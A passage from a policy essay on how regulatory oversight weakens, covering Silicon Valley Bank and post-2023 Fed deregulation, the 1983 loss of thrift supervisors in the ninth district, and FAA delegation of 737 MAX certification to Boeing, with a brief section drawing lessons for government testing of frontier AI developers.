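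| Net stable funding ratio (stable funding over a year) | Not yet applied | Full ratio | No: the bank would have passed |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of capital | Counted | Partly: the main capital ratio falls from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the requirement |
| Fed stress test | First test due in 2024 | Annual from 2020 | Only if the scenario included a steep rise in rates |
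| Bank's own stress tests of capital | None required | Annual and mid-year | Possibly: the bank had to devise scenarios for its own weaknesses |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Quarterly | Monthly | Yes, but the quarterly tests had already caught it |

The liquidity coverage ratio is the best evidence for the review's case. In February 2023 the bank was about $14 billion short of the full requirement. If the old rule had applied, the bank would have had to hold more liquid assets or change its business, and outsiders would have seen its ratio every quarter. That might have pushed the bank to raise capital in 2022, when investors were calmer, but it could also have started the run earlier.

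But $14 billion is only a tenth of the $142 billion that customers withdrew or tried to withdraw in two days. Russo estimates that the bank would have needed a ratio of 200% to survive the run, twice what the old rule required. The bank could also have avoided the full rule by reducing its foreign business, as the review acknowledges. Clifford Chance's *What we are learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023) adds that the bank could have met the rule's limits on asset types by switching to long-dated government bonds, which would have left it just as exposed to rising rates.

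Russo's statistical argument is weaker. He models the bank's deposits with two decades of quarterly data and concludes that meeting the 100% ratio would have lowered the risk of running out of liquid assets by less than one percentage point. But in his stress scenario the risk starts at only 0.7%, and the extra assets remove most of it (0.6 points). More importantly, a run like the one that happened is practically impossible in his model, at least for a solvent bank in ordinary conditions, so its estimates are of little use for judging the risk of runs.

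Counting unrealised losses under the old rule would have helped only partly, because the rule excluded the bonds that the bank said it would hold until they matured, which made up most of the portfolio. It covered only the bonds that the bank classed as available for sale, on which it had unrealised losses of $2.5 billion before tax.

The strongest evidence against relying on rules alone comes from a liquidity rule that survived the loosening. From July 2022, it required Silicon Valley Bank to run internal liquidity stress tests and hold enough liquid assets to pass them. The bank failed the tests repeatedly and switched to less cautious assumptions. According to the review, the shortfall violated the Fed's regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors treated it as an "operational" matter. Stricter rules would probably have produced earlier warnings, but supervisors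 were already failing to act on the warnings they had. In his letter with the review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), Barr conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

### A brief tightening and a retreat

After the review, the Fed promised tougher supervision and stricter rules. In July 2023 it and the other federal banking agencies proposed new capital requirements that would have applied a stricter calculation to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, this would have largely ended the 2019 tailoring. Some banks would have needed up to 20% more capital, according to *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* (Schroeder, 2026). Banks ran an unprecedented campaign against the plan,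 won over many members of Congress and divided the regulators. The plan was unfinished when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his appointees sided with the industry.

In March 2026 the agencies published a replacement proposal that would reduce required capital by 4.8% at the largest banks, 5.2% at large regional banks and 7.8% at smaller ones. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as Vice Chair for Supervision, led the work. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), she considers the first reforms after 2008 necessary but says experience has shown that some requirements on low-risk activities are excessive. Barr, who remained on the Board, cast the only vote against the proposal and called the changes to the surcharge on the eight most interconnected banks "unnecessary and unwise".

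The package would also tighten one rule in direct response to the failure. Large regional banks would have to count most unrealised gains and losses on bonds available for sale in their capital, phased in over five years, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*. Silicon Valley Bank had used the option to leave these out, which let it report higher capital.

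On 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6 to 1 to finalise changes to its stress tests. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will invite comment on its models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging makes requirements steadier. If one test implies a buffer of 3% and the next 5%, the bank needs 4%. But if the bank really has become riskier, the requirement reflects only half of the change in the first year. Publishing the models lets outsiders find errors, but it also makes it easier for banks to choose assets whose risk the models underestimate.

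### The new approach to supervision

Bowman changed supervision faster than she changed the rules because she could make many of the supervisory changes by memo. In late October 2025 she told staff that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink from nearly 500 authorised positions to about 350 by the end of 2026. The reduction would come mainly through attrition, retirements and voluntary departures, and she wanted as much of it as possible to be voluntary, according to a memo seen by Banking Dive. The plan covers only the division in Washington. Most examiners work for the Reserve Banks, so examinations won't necessarily fall by 30%. Former regulators warned in Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* that the departures could make the division less efficient. Nobody yet knows how banks will respond, but economists have estimated what happened after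 earlier losses of examiners.

The same week, the division sent staff supervisory principles, which the Fed published on 18 November. They tell examiners to focus on material financial risks, those that could seriously damage a bank's finances, and not to pay excessive attention to processes and documentation. Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) notes that staff must not assume existing practices will continue. When the Fed updated the principles in May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) judged that they favoured banks on balance, in both procedure and substance.

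Early in 2026, examiners began reviewing old findings under the new standard. According to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*, they would keep a finding only if the weakness, left uncorrected, would create "a significant probability of higher-than-normal harm" to the bank's finances. Concerns about policies, procedures or controls would not be enough. The review excluded material risks and consumer matters.

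Bowman's reasons, like Barr's, draw on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. In the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025), she says that the approach is "not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it". In *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, she argues that supervision can drift towards subjective or tangential issues and away from the risks that cause banks to fail. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did write many findings about technology and only one about interest rates.

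The bank's ratings, however, suggest that reviewing processes can reveal problems that financial ratings miss. In August 2022 supervisors rated its capital and liquidity as satisfactory and only its governance as deficient. The financial ratings were wrong, while the governance rating, which was based on processes, gave a warning. Bowman could answer that examiners would have judged the finances better if they had spent less time on everything else, which is possible. But the new standard requires examiners to show probable financial harm before they issue a finding, and the 2023 review found that the need to gather more evidence had contributed to the delays. The principles also call for early action, so the standard's effect will depend largely on which instruction examiners take more seriously.

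Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports, citing unnamed sources, that some examiners took the new policies to mean that they should not be tough on banks. Several of the sources said that supervisors had sidelined or removed examiners after banks complained to Bowman. If this is accurate, it is a sign of capture as well as open deregulation, and it could affect how many more examiners do their jobs than the ones sidelined or removed.

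Some of the reorganisation could make supervision firmer. In October 2026 Bowman announced that supervision would be divided into five regions, each with one accountable leader, instead of 12 districts. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that she cited the Starling Advisory Group's preliminary independent review of the failure. In her view, committees had slowed decisions and obscured who was responsible. The 2023 review had also criticised the need for consensus between Washington and the Reserve Banks, so Barr and Bowman agree on at least this part of the diagnosis.

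She also said that the Fed would consider raising the fixed dollar thresholds at which stricter rules apply and updating them every five years for inflation and economic growth. A fixed threshold brings more banks under the stricter rules over time, because banks cross it just by growing with the economy. Updating it would prevent this, but Silicon Valley Bank had grown far faster than the economy.

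Judged by the signs discussed earlier, some of the changes are corrections. The new treatment of bond losses fixes a specific problem, and clearer responsibility addresses a documented fault. But the staff cuts and the higher threshold for findings reduce monitoring in general, which was the most worrying of those signs.

### A buffer for good times

National authorities decide when to raise or lower Basel III's countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that banks must hold during credit booms. They normally set it between zero and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). They usually give a year's notice of an increase but can cut the buffer immediately in a downturn. With a 2% buffer, a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra $10 billion of capital. If it falls short, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. When the authority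 releases the buffer, the bank can use that capital to absorb losses and keep lending.

In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has adjusted the buffer repeatedly. It announced an increase to 0.5% in March 2016 but cancelled it that July, after the vote to leave the European Union. The rate reached 1% in November 2018. The committee had already announced a further rise to 2% when the pandemic began, but in March 2020 it cancelled the rise and cut the rate to zero. It later rebuilt the buffer, which reached 2% in July 2023.

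The Fed, by contrast, kept its countercyclical capital buffer at zero throughout the expansion that ended in 2020, and had never raised it by the time Silicon Valley Bank failed. In 2019 one governor, Lael Brainard, voted against keeping it at zero. Other officials thought the ordinary capital requirements were already high enough for good and bad times.

Much of the difference comes from where each country sets the rate by default. The British committee aims for a positive rate when risks are normal, so it doesn't have to identify a boom before it asks for more capital. The Fed's policy is to raise the rate when risks are meaningfully above normal, so officials have to declare a danger while business is going well, which is when Aizenman would expect the least support for it. The British approach is less strict than the headline rate suggests, because regulators planned to offset the higher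 normal rate by reducing other capital requirements. Its main advantage is that regulators can release more of the capital in a crisis.

The 2019 tailoring rules exempted banks like Silicon Valley Bank from the US countercyclical capital buffer. Because the buffer's rate was zero, the exemption did not change how much capital those banks had to hold.

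## What happened when bank examiners left

When an American supervisory office moved in 1983, it lost nearly all its field staff within months, while the rules for the institutions under it stayed the same. The move therefore comes much closer to testing how much staffing matters by itself than the failure of Silicon Valley Bank does, because in that case the rules, the examiners' instructions and the bank's size all changed within a few years.

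### Two supervisors for nearly 500 institutions

The institutions were savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent the money to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks oversaw them. Each bank employed supervisors, who visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed the thrifts' boards to fix problems. A separate group of examiners, who worked for a federal board in Washington, checked the books for technical compliance but had no authority to question what a loan was worth.

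The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and its office was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence declined. The Washington board approved it in 1983, citing Dallas's airport, and the office moved that September. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Only two of the eleven who moved were field supervisors. They split a district of nearly 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles. Later in the thrift crisis, a supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

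Fewer examiners left, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the following year, while the national average held steady. The decline in scrutiny was larger than that, because most of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day instead of the usual several days. In fiscal year 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. A federal order to cut staff also made it harder to hire replacements, and scrutiny took about two years to return to normal.

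### What the thrifts did

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment. Regulators usually send more examiners to troubled banks, so simply comparing banks with more and fewer examiners could make examinations look harmful. Here the reasons for the change were unrelated to how risky the thrifts were, and no one planned to lose the supervisors. Before the move, the president of the Little Rock bank wrote that keeping them was especially important because no job market could readily supply their skills.

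The study follows the roughly 170 thrifts in the district that had federal charters and compares them with federally chartered thrifts in the rest of the contiguous United States, which faced the same rules. Its method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the ninth district) − (change elsewhere)

For example, if risky investments had risen from 10% to 15% of assets in the ninth district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if risky investments would have changed by the same amount in both groups had the office stayed. The two groups did follow parallel trends in the year before the office moved.

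Kandrac and Schlusche counted three kinds of investment as risky: loans on commercial property, loans for buying and developing land, and stakes in subsidiaries that did business the thrifts could not do themselves. In 1980 and 1982, Congress had given thrifts much more freedom to make such investments, and most managers had little experience with them. These investments made up 9.8% of the average ninth-district thrift's assets at the end of 1982.

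After the supervisors left, that share rose by an average of about 5 percentage points more than elsewhere over the period up to June 1985, or by 3.3 to 3.6 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and the thrifts' own finances. By the end of that year the gap had grown to over 7 points. Thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets by the mid-1980s, which left them little to absorb losses on such loans. At that level, a thrift with $100 million in assets and an extra $7 million in risky loans would have lost all its capital if half of those loans had proved worthless.

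The thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than those elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, which made the thrifts look safer, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to thrifts in other districts.

The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana does not explain the result. Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri both produced little oil, but thrifts in Arkansas increased their risky investments by about 5 points more than thrifts in Missouri, which belonged to another district. Texas thrifts did not behave differently from others in the ninth district. Desperation does not explain the result either, because thrifts with little capital took on no more additional risk than well-capitalised ones. Commercial banks in the same district, which had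 a different supervisor, showed no significant change.

Early in 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners to the ninth district for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The gap in risky investment stopped growing when the extra staff arrived.

### The cost of later failures

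Thrifts failed in large numbers during the rest of the decade. Those that failed in the ninth district between 1983 and 1990 cost the public insurance fund an amount equal to 81% of their assets, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. After adjusting for the thrifts' finances and local conditions, Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the difference between the ninth district and the rest was about 30 percentage points. They attribute it to insolvent thrifts staying open longer and to the fund ending up with more of their bad assets because no buyer would take them.

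This comparison is weaker than the one for lending because it doesn't cover the period before the examiners left. It compares failed thrifts in one region with failed thrifts elsewhere, at a time when that region's economy had particular problems. Commercial banks are again a useful check, since they lent in the same economy and their failures in the district cost about as much as elsewhere. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) also supports the point about delay. It finds that stricter supervision during the global financial crisis made troubled banks recognise more losses and made closure more likely and faster.

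Kandrac and Schlusche also estimate that the missing supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the fund $5.4 billion. This figure deserves more caution because they inferred the failures from the increase in risky investment. They calculated that an increase of that size raised the chance of failure in other districts by about 5 percentage points. Twenty-four failures is 5% of all the district's thrifts, but the study measured the change in investment only at the 170 or so with federal charters. For those alone, the same calculation gives eight or nine failures. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), keeps the main conclusions on risk, failures and their cost.

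The ninth district lost a far larger share of its supervisors than the 30% cut planned for the Federal Reserve's supervision division in Washington. Its experience shows what happens when supervision nearly stops just after firms have gained new ways to take risks, but not whether cutting a tenth or a third of supervisors would have a proportionate effect, a smaller one or none.

### Smaller changes in who examines a bank

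Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied a less drastic change in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, the closure of field offices by American bank regulators. After a closure, the banks that the office had supervised paid out more cash to shareholders, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. The effects were stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor, according to the researchers' 2017 summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* They think distance makes it harder to collect "soft" information, such as an impression of how competent a manager is.

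Regulators choose which offices to close, so closures are less accidental than the Little Rock move. But in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage also find that banks lent more and took more risk after closures, followed by larger loan losses and more failures in 2008 and 2009. Banks might capture local supervisors more easily, which would be a reason to close local offices. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh this danger.

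A bank's treatment can also depend on which agency's examiners visit. After a 1994 law, most banks with state charters began to alternate between state and federal examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months. The examiners apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity, and later its sensitivity to market risk. Because the turns follow a schedule, federal examiners don't systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two groups' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

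Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by upgrading more often. The difference was largest for the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, although this is a correlation and those states may have differed in other ways.

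The study found that local unemployment best explained state examiners' leniency, which suggests that state regulators worried about harming the local economy. It found no sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. A lack of money and skilled staff also contributed. But as Kandrac and Schlusche point out, Agarwal and colleagues found no link between leniency and the number of examiners. The ninth district's 250 visiting examiners suggest that the number does matter, at least when there are very few examiners to begin with.

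The effect of supervisory hours is harder to study, because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoid this problem by using the Fed's regional structure. The largest banks in each district receive extra attention, so a bank that ranks near the top in one district may get more hours than a bank of the same size in a district with bigger ones. Compared with similar banks elsewhere, the top-ranked banks held less risky loans and suffered less when the industry did badly, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

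Smaller banks may go longer between examinations, so Rezende and Wu compared banks on either side of the size limit. They found fewer loan losses where examinations were more frequent, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2017 draft. Hirtle and Kovner reviewed the wider literature in *Bank Supervision* (2020) and concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but found less agreement about whether it has drawbacks.

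### Do examiners soften in good times?

If regulators become complacent, we would expect examiners to rate banks more generously during a boom than the banks' condition justifies. Berger, Kyle and Scalise (2001), in *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher during the Credit Crunch?*, tested this with confidential ratings from 1986 to 1998. They modelled each rating using the financial information examiners consult, then checked whether banks in the same condition received different ratings in different years.

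Examiners were slightly harsher in the credit crunch of 1989 to 1992 and slightly more lenient in the boom that followed. About 3% of banks got a better or worse rating than they otherwise would have, and examiners judged at most about 1% of loans differently. A typical bank had a 22% chance of getting the top rating under the standards of the crunch and a 25% chance under those of the boom.

The results are also mixed. Examiners in the boom were easier on individual loans than in the years before the crunch but harsher in their overall ratings, so they did not become steadily more lenient. Some of the easing was also open policy. In 1993 the federal agencies announced a joint programme to encourage lending, which let most banks make some small business loans with minimal paperwork.

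The effect on lending was small too. If examiners classed an additional 1% of a bank's assets as problem loans, the bank's growth fell by only about 0.7 percentage points over the next three years. Bassett, Lee and Spiller (2015) also estimated how rating standards changed over time and, according to Kandrac and Schlusche, found that tighter standards led to slower credit growth. This suggests that the standards affect lending, but not that they loosen whenever business is good.

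Studies like these could underestimate leniency because they assume that banks report their condition accurately. In the ninth district, thrifts' reported capital improved while the more reliable measure got worse, so someone comparing ratings with reported capital might have concluded that the thrifts deserved better ratings. Examiners also judge a bank's capital largely against that of similar banks, so if all of them weaken together, each may keep its rating.

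Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners, by contrast, became more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was doing badly. This looks more like reluctance to add to local hardship than like complacency. There is better evidence that supervisors lose funding or staff in good times, as happened in the booms for which Dagher found figures. The need for supervisors can then rise when the boom ends. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend note that supervisory resources have often become very scarce during periods of major banking distress.

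### From banks to frontier AI

Kandrac and Schlusche could measure the effect of losing supervisors because hundreds of similar thrifts kept theirs. Frontier developers are few and differ greatly from one another. If a national testing body loses staff, it loses them for every developer it tests, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers would therefore struggle to detect a change in developers' behaviour, even one as large as the change at the thrifts.

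Firms have an incentive to take more risk when nobody is likely to check, however many firms there are, but the strength of that incentive depends on what an inspector can do. Thrift supervisors could demand changes from a board, and Washington could order a thrift to stop a practice or remove its managers. Government testers without legal powers have less influence over AI developers, so their departure might change developers' behaviour less. The Little Rock result is more relevant to the AI Office, which can impose fines.

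The quick recovery in 1986 is probably the finding least likely to apply to AI. The 250 visiting examiners knew nothing about the individual thrifts, but they knew how to examine a thrift, and eleven other districts could spare them. Methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled, and a government can't borrow hundreds of trained evaluators from elsewhere. A testing body that lost its specialists might need years to replace them, while developers kept releasing models.

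Examiners could differ more in AI than in banking because evaluation methods are unsettled. Federal and state bank examiners disagreed most about management, where they had to rely on judgement. Much of an AI evaluation depends on judgement because there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough, so two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same model. The lack of evidence for a revolving door in banking is also less reassuring for AI, because a bank examiner has thousands of potential employers and an AI evaluator may have only a few, all of them companies whose models the evaluator tests.

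The small number of developers does help, because a small team could get to know each one well enough to collect the soft information that banks' local supervisors had, but only if the developers gave it access.

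## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can check less without changing its rules or cutting its staff if it lets a firm's own employees do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly, has delegated checks in this way for decades. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, several investigations examined how well this delegation had worked.

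### How the FAA delegates

The FAA approves an aircraft in stages. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules, a production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build the design reliably, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the design and is safe. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, Boeing's ordinary engineers supply data to a separate unit inside the company, whose members decide whether the work complies with the rules. Boeing pays these delegated staff, but they legally represent the FAA, which audits the unit.

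The FAA adopted the rule for the programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005 but did not implement it until 2009 (Anchorage Daily News, 2024). The FAA had previously approved individual engineers at a manufacturer, but under the new system it authorised the company to choose its own delegated staff. A contributor to a forum discussion, *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA* (2020), notes that FAA staff no longer directly supervise Boeing's delegated staff. The FAA therefore lost some personal knowledge of these staff, of the kind local bank supervisors had of managers.

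The FAA wanted to standardise its oversight and reduce its workload, according to *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA. The FAA also cited a lack of funding, and Boeing's engineers knew far more about Boeing's aircraft than the FAA did. Congress also wanted faster approvals. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which became law just over three weeks before the first crash, made full use of delegation one of the FAA's performance objectives.

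Contributors to a forum discussion argued about the ratio of 42 FAA staff to 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated work for the agency, or about one to 36. One called the ratio misleading because the 1,500 worked across the whole company, only a fraction of them on the MAX, and many did routine tasks. The objection is fair, but Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the inspector general found the FAA lacked the expertise and staff to oversee these employees adequately.

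### The certification of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to pitch up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down without pilot input by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

Between 2012 and 2014 the FAA and Boeing worked out which parts of the certification the FAA would supervise directly and which it would delegate, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. FAA engineers tried to keep the more critical assessments. But the MAX was nine months behind its rival, the Airbus A320neo, and several FAA experts said their managers had pressed them to work faster, according to a press report reproduced in the forum thread *Delegated to Boeing*. One former FAA engineer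 recalled that, halfway through, managers asked the team to reconsider which assessments to keep.

Boeing's engineers carried out the safety assessments of MCAS. During development, the company greatly increased the software's ability to lower the plane's nose. Boeing did not submit certification documents about this change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but its certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, as Courthouse News reported. They were therefore relying on an outdated description of the software.

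MCAS could also malfunction if a single sensor failed, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, false readings led the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

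### How far delegation was to blame

Both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to the inspector general. Democratic staff argued in the House report that when a compliant aircraft crashes twice in five months, the regulatory system itself must be flawed. They blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Two senior Republicans on the committee were less critical, saying in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020) that the agency had followed its process but that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined. Neither side claimed that anyone had relaxed the MAX's safety standards, which had stayed the same on paper but were applied less strictly.

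Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA's own flight-test staff failed to pass on what they knew, so the agency might have missed the change even if it had done all the work itself. The rules for modified aircraft were also a problem. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the FAA's guidance did not properly cover adding new technology to an existing model. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft.

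Delegation made these faults harder to catch because an FAA engineer supervising Boeing's assessment of MCAS could approve it without knowing that the design had changed, unless someone reported the change. An engineer assessing MCAS personally would have needed the current design.

Boeing's delegated staff were also not independent enough. The inspector general found that some engineers had worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf, World of Aviation reported. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was responsible for preparing engines to pass tests that he also ran for the FAA. In one of two cases that Boeing settled for $1.21 million, the FAA alleged that the company had set up its delegation programme improperly and put undue pressure on delegated staff, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of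 FAA oversight*.

The charge of capture is harder to assess. FAA managers who press their engineers to hurry may be favouring the manufacturer, or they may have too few engineers and a long queue of work. These explanations are hard to separate because a regulator that depends on a firm's expertise is less able to challenge it.

### Reform and the door-plug failure

In November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the FAA stopped Boeing's delegated staff from issuing airworthiness certificates for it. FAA employees then reviewed every new MAX in person. The agency did the same for the Boeing 787 in February 2022 because of production defects. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority.

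In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It strengthened staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing, allowed larger penalties for manufacturers that pressure delegated staff, and told the FAA to eliminate or minimise such interference. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which addresses the missing information about MCAS. The FAA must now approve new delegated staff individually, which addresses Boeing's freedom to choose its own checkers.

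The new rules on pressure were slow to take effect. The FAA issued instructions in September 2022, but Boeing did not publish an approved manual for handling allegations until June 2023. Before then, Boeing took almost six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, but still left out details that the FAA needed. The inspector general examined 34 allegations and found that the FAA had closed only 14, taking an average of 335 days. An employee who reported pressure over an aircraft might therefore wait nearly a year for an answer, long after Boeing had delivered the aircraft.

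In August 2023 FAA officials nevertheless asked to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for both models again. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed the official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors might have become stricter, but the data did not show improvement. For the 787, the FAA had results from only three inspections. It had no criteria for returning the authority, and the managers who supported the request did not know about the open investigations into pressure on delegated staff.

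Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Factory workers had opened the plug so that damaged rivets could be replaced, and a photograph taken after they closed it showed no retaining bolts in three visible places.

The door plug accident complicates the case against delegation, because it happened even though the FAA had taken back the final check and its employees had been issuing the certificates for every new MAX for over four years. The cabin lining covers the door plug in a finished aircraft, so a missing bolt would have been easier to find during production.

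The number of FAA audits was a poor measure of how strictly the agency oversaw Boeing's production. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required only 54. But inspectors chose what to examine partly according to their own experience and rarely came outside the weekday first shift, so they could not see some of the tasks that Boeing did at other times. They also treated most problems as isolated. Of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classed only three as systemic, the category that would have made Boeing look for an underlying cause.

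After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and demanded an improvement plan from Boeing. In a special audit, it recorded 23 examples of employees failing to follow processes or lacking proficiency (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). By comparison, repairing faulty work on the 787 cost more than $5.8 billion. The production limit probably mattered far more to Boeing than the fines because it restricted how many aircraft the company could sell.

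### The return of authority

In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. From 29 September, it let the company issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency said that its inspections and Boeing's had produced comparable findings about production quality over eight months.

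This was much better evidence than the FAA had in 2023. Alternating weeks let the agency compare two groups of inspectors doing the same work, as the rotation between state and federal bank examiners did. If Boeing's staff had been lenient, they should have recorded fewer problems than the FAA's. But the announcement included no figures and no standard for how close the findings had to be to count as comparable. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors and that its decision depended on the result. The comparison ended when Boeing took over every week, so a later decline in standards would be harder to detect.

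The production limit rose over the same period. The FAA allowed 42 MAX aircraft a month in October 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, hopes to reach 63 eventually. At 47 a month instead of 38, the same number of inspectors would have about 19% less time for each aircraft. Letting Boeing issue the final certificates again offsets some of this by freeing FAA staff to inspect earlier stages of production, which is the agency's stated reason for the change. By September 2026, Boeing had still not stabilised production at the new rate because wing output had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

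Boeing cannot approve the designs of the new MAX 7 and MAX 10 by itself. Ostrower reports in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that Boeing and the FAA held a final meeting in October 2026 on certifying the MAX 10, and that approval could follow within days.

The 2023 request looks complacent by the signs that separate a correction from complacency. The later return looks more like a correction, because the FAA first tested whether it was safe. It is not yet clear whether the FAA will use the freed time for more demanding inspections or gradually lose the staff.

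### Delegation that works

The House report is highly critical of the FAA, but it acknowledges "significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades", a period when the agency delegated extensively. This is evidence that delegation is compatible with a very good safety record, but weaker evidence that delegation caused the improvement, since aircraft technology and pilot training were also changing.

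The practical argument for delegation is stronger. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. At roughly 100 audits a year, each covering one new process, the FAA would need almost 70 years to examine them all, even if it ignored suppliers. An audit can cover several processes, but the FAA would also have to repeat its checks as production changed. View from the Wing argues that the agency could never reproduce Boeing's technical organisation. It says, without giving a source, that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Boeing also finds many of its own faults. It voluntarily disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance that the FAA handled in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

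The FAA has to delegate some checks, and the best candidates are routine checks against a settled standard, because an outsider can repeat a sample and see whether the results agree. The final inspections of 2025 and 2026 were of this kind. MCAS was a poor candidate to delegate because it was new, its safety depended on judgements about how pilots would react, and its design changed after the FAA and Boeing had divided up the work. A sensible rule would require the FAA to reconsider the delegation whenever the design changes significantly, and the firm to report such changes to the officials who rely on the old description.

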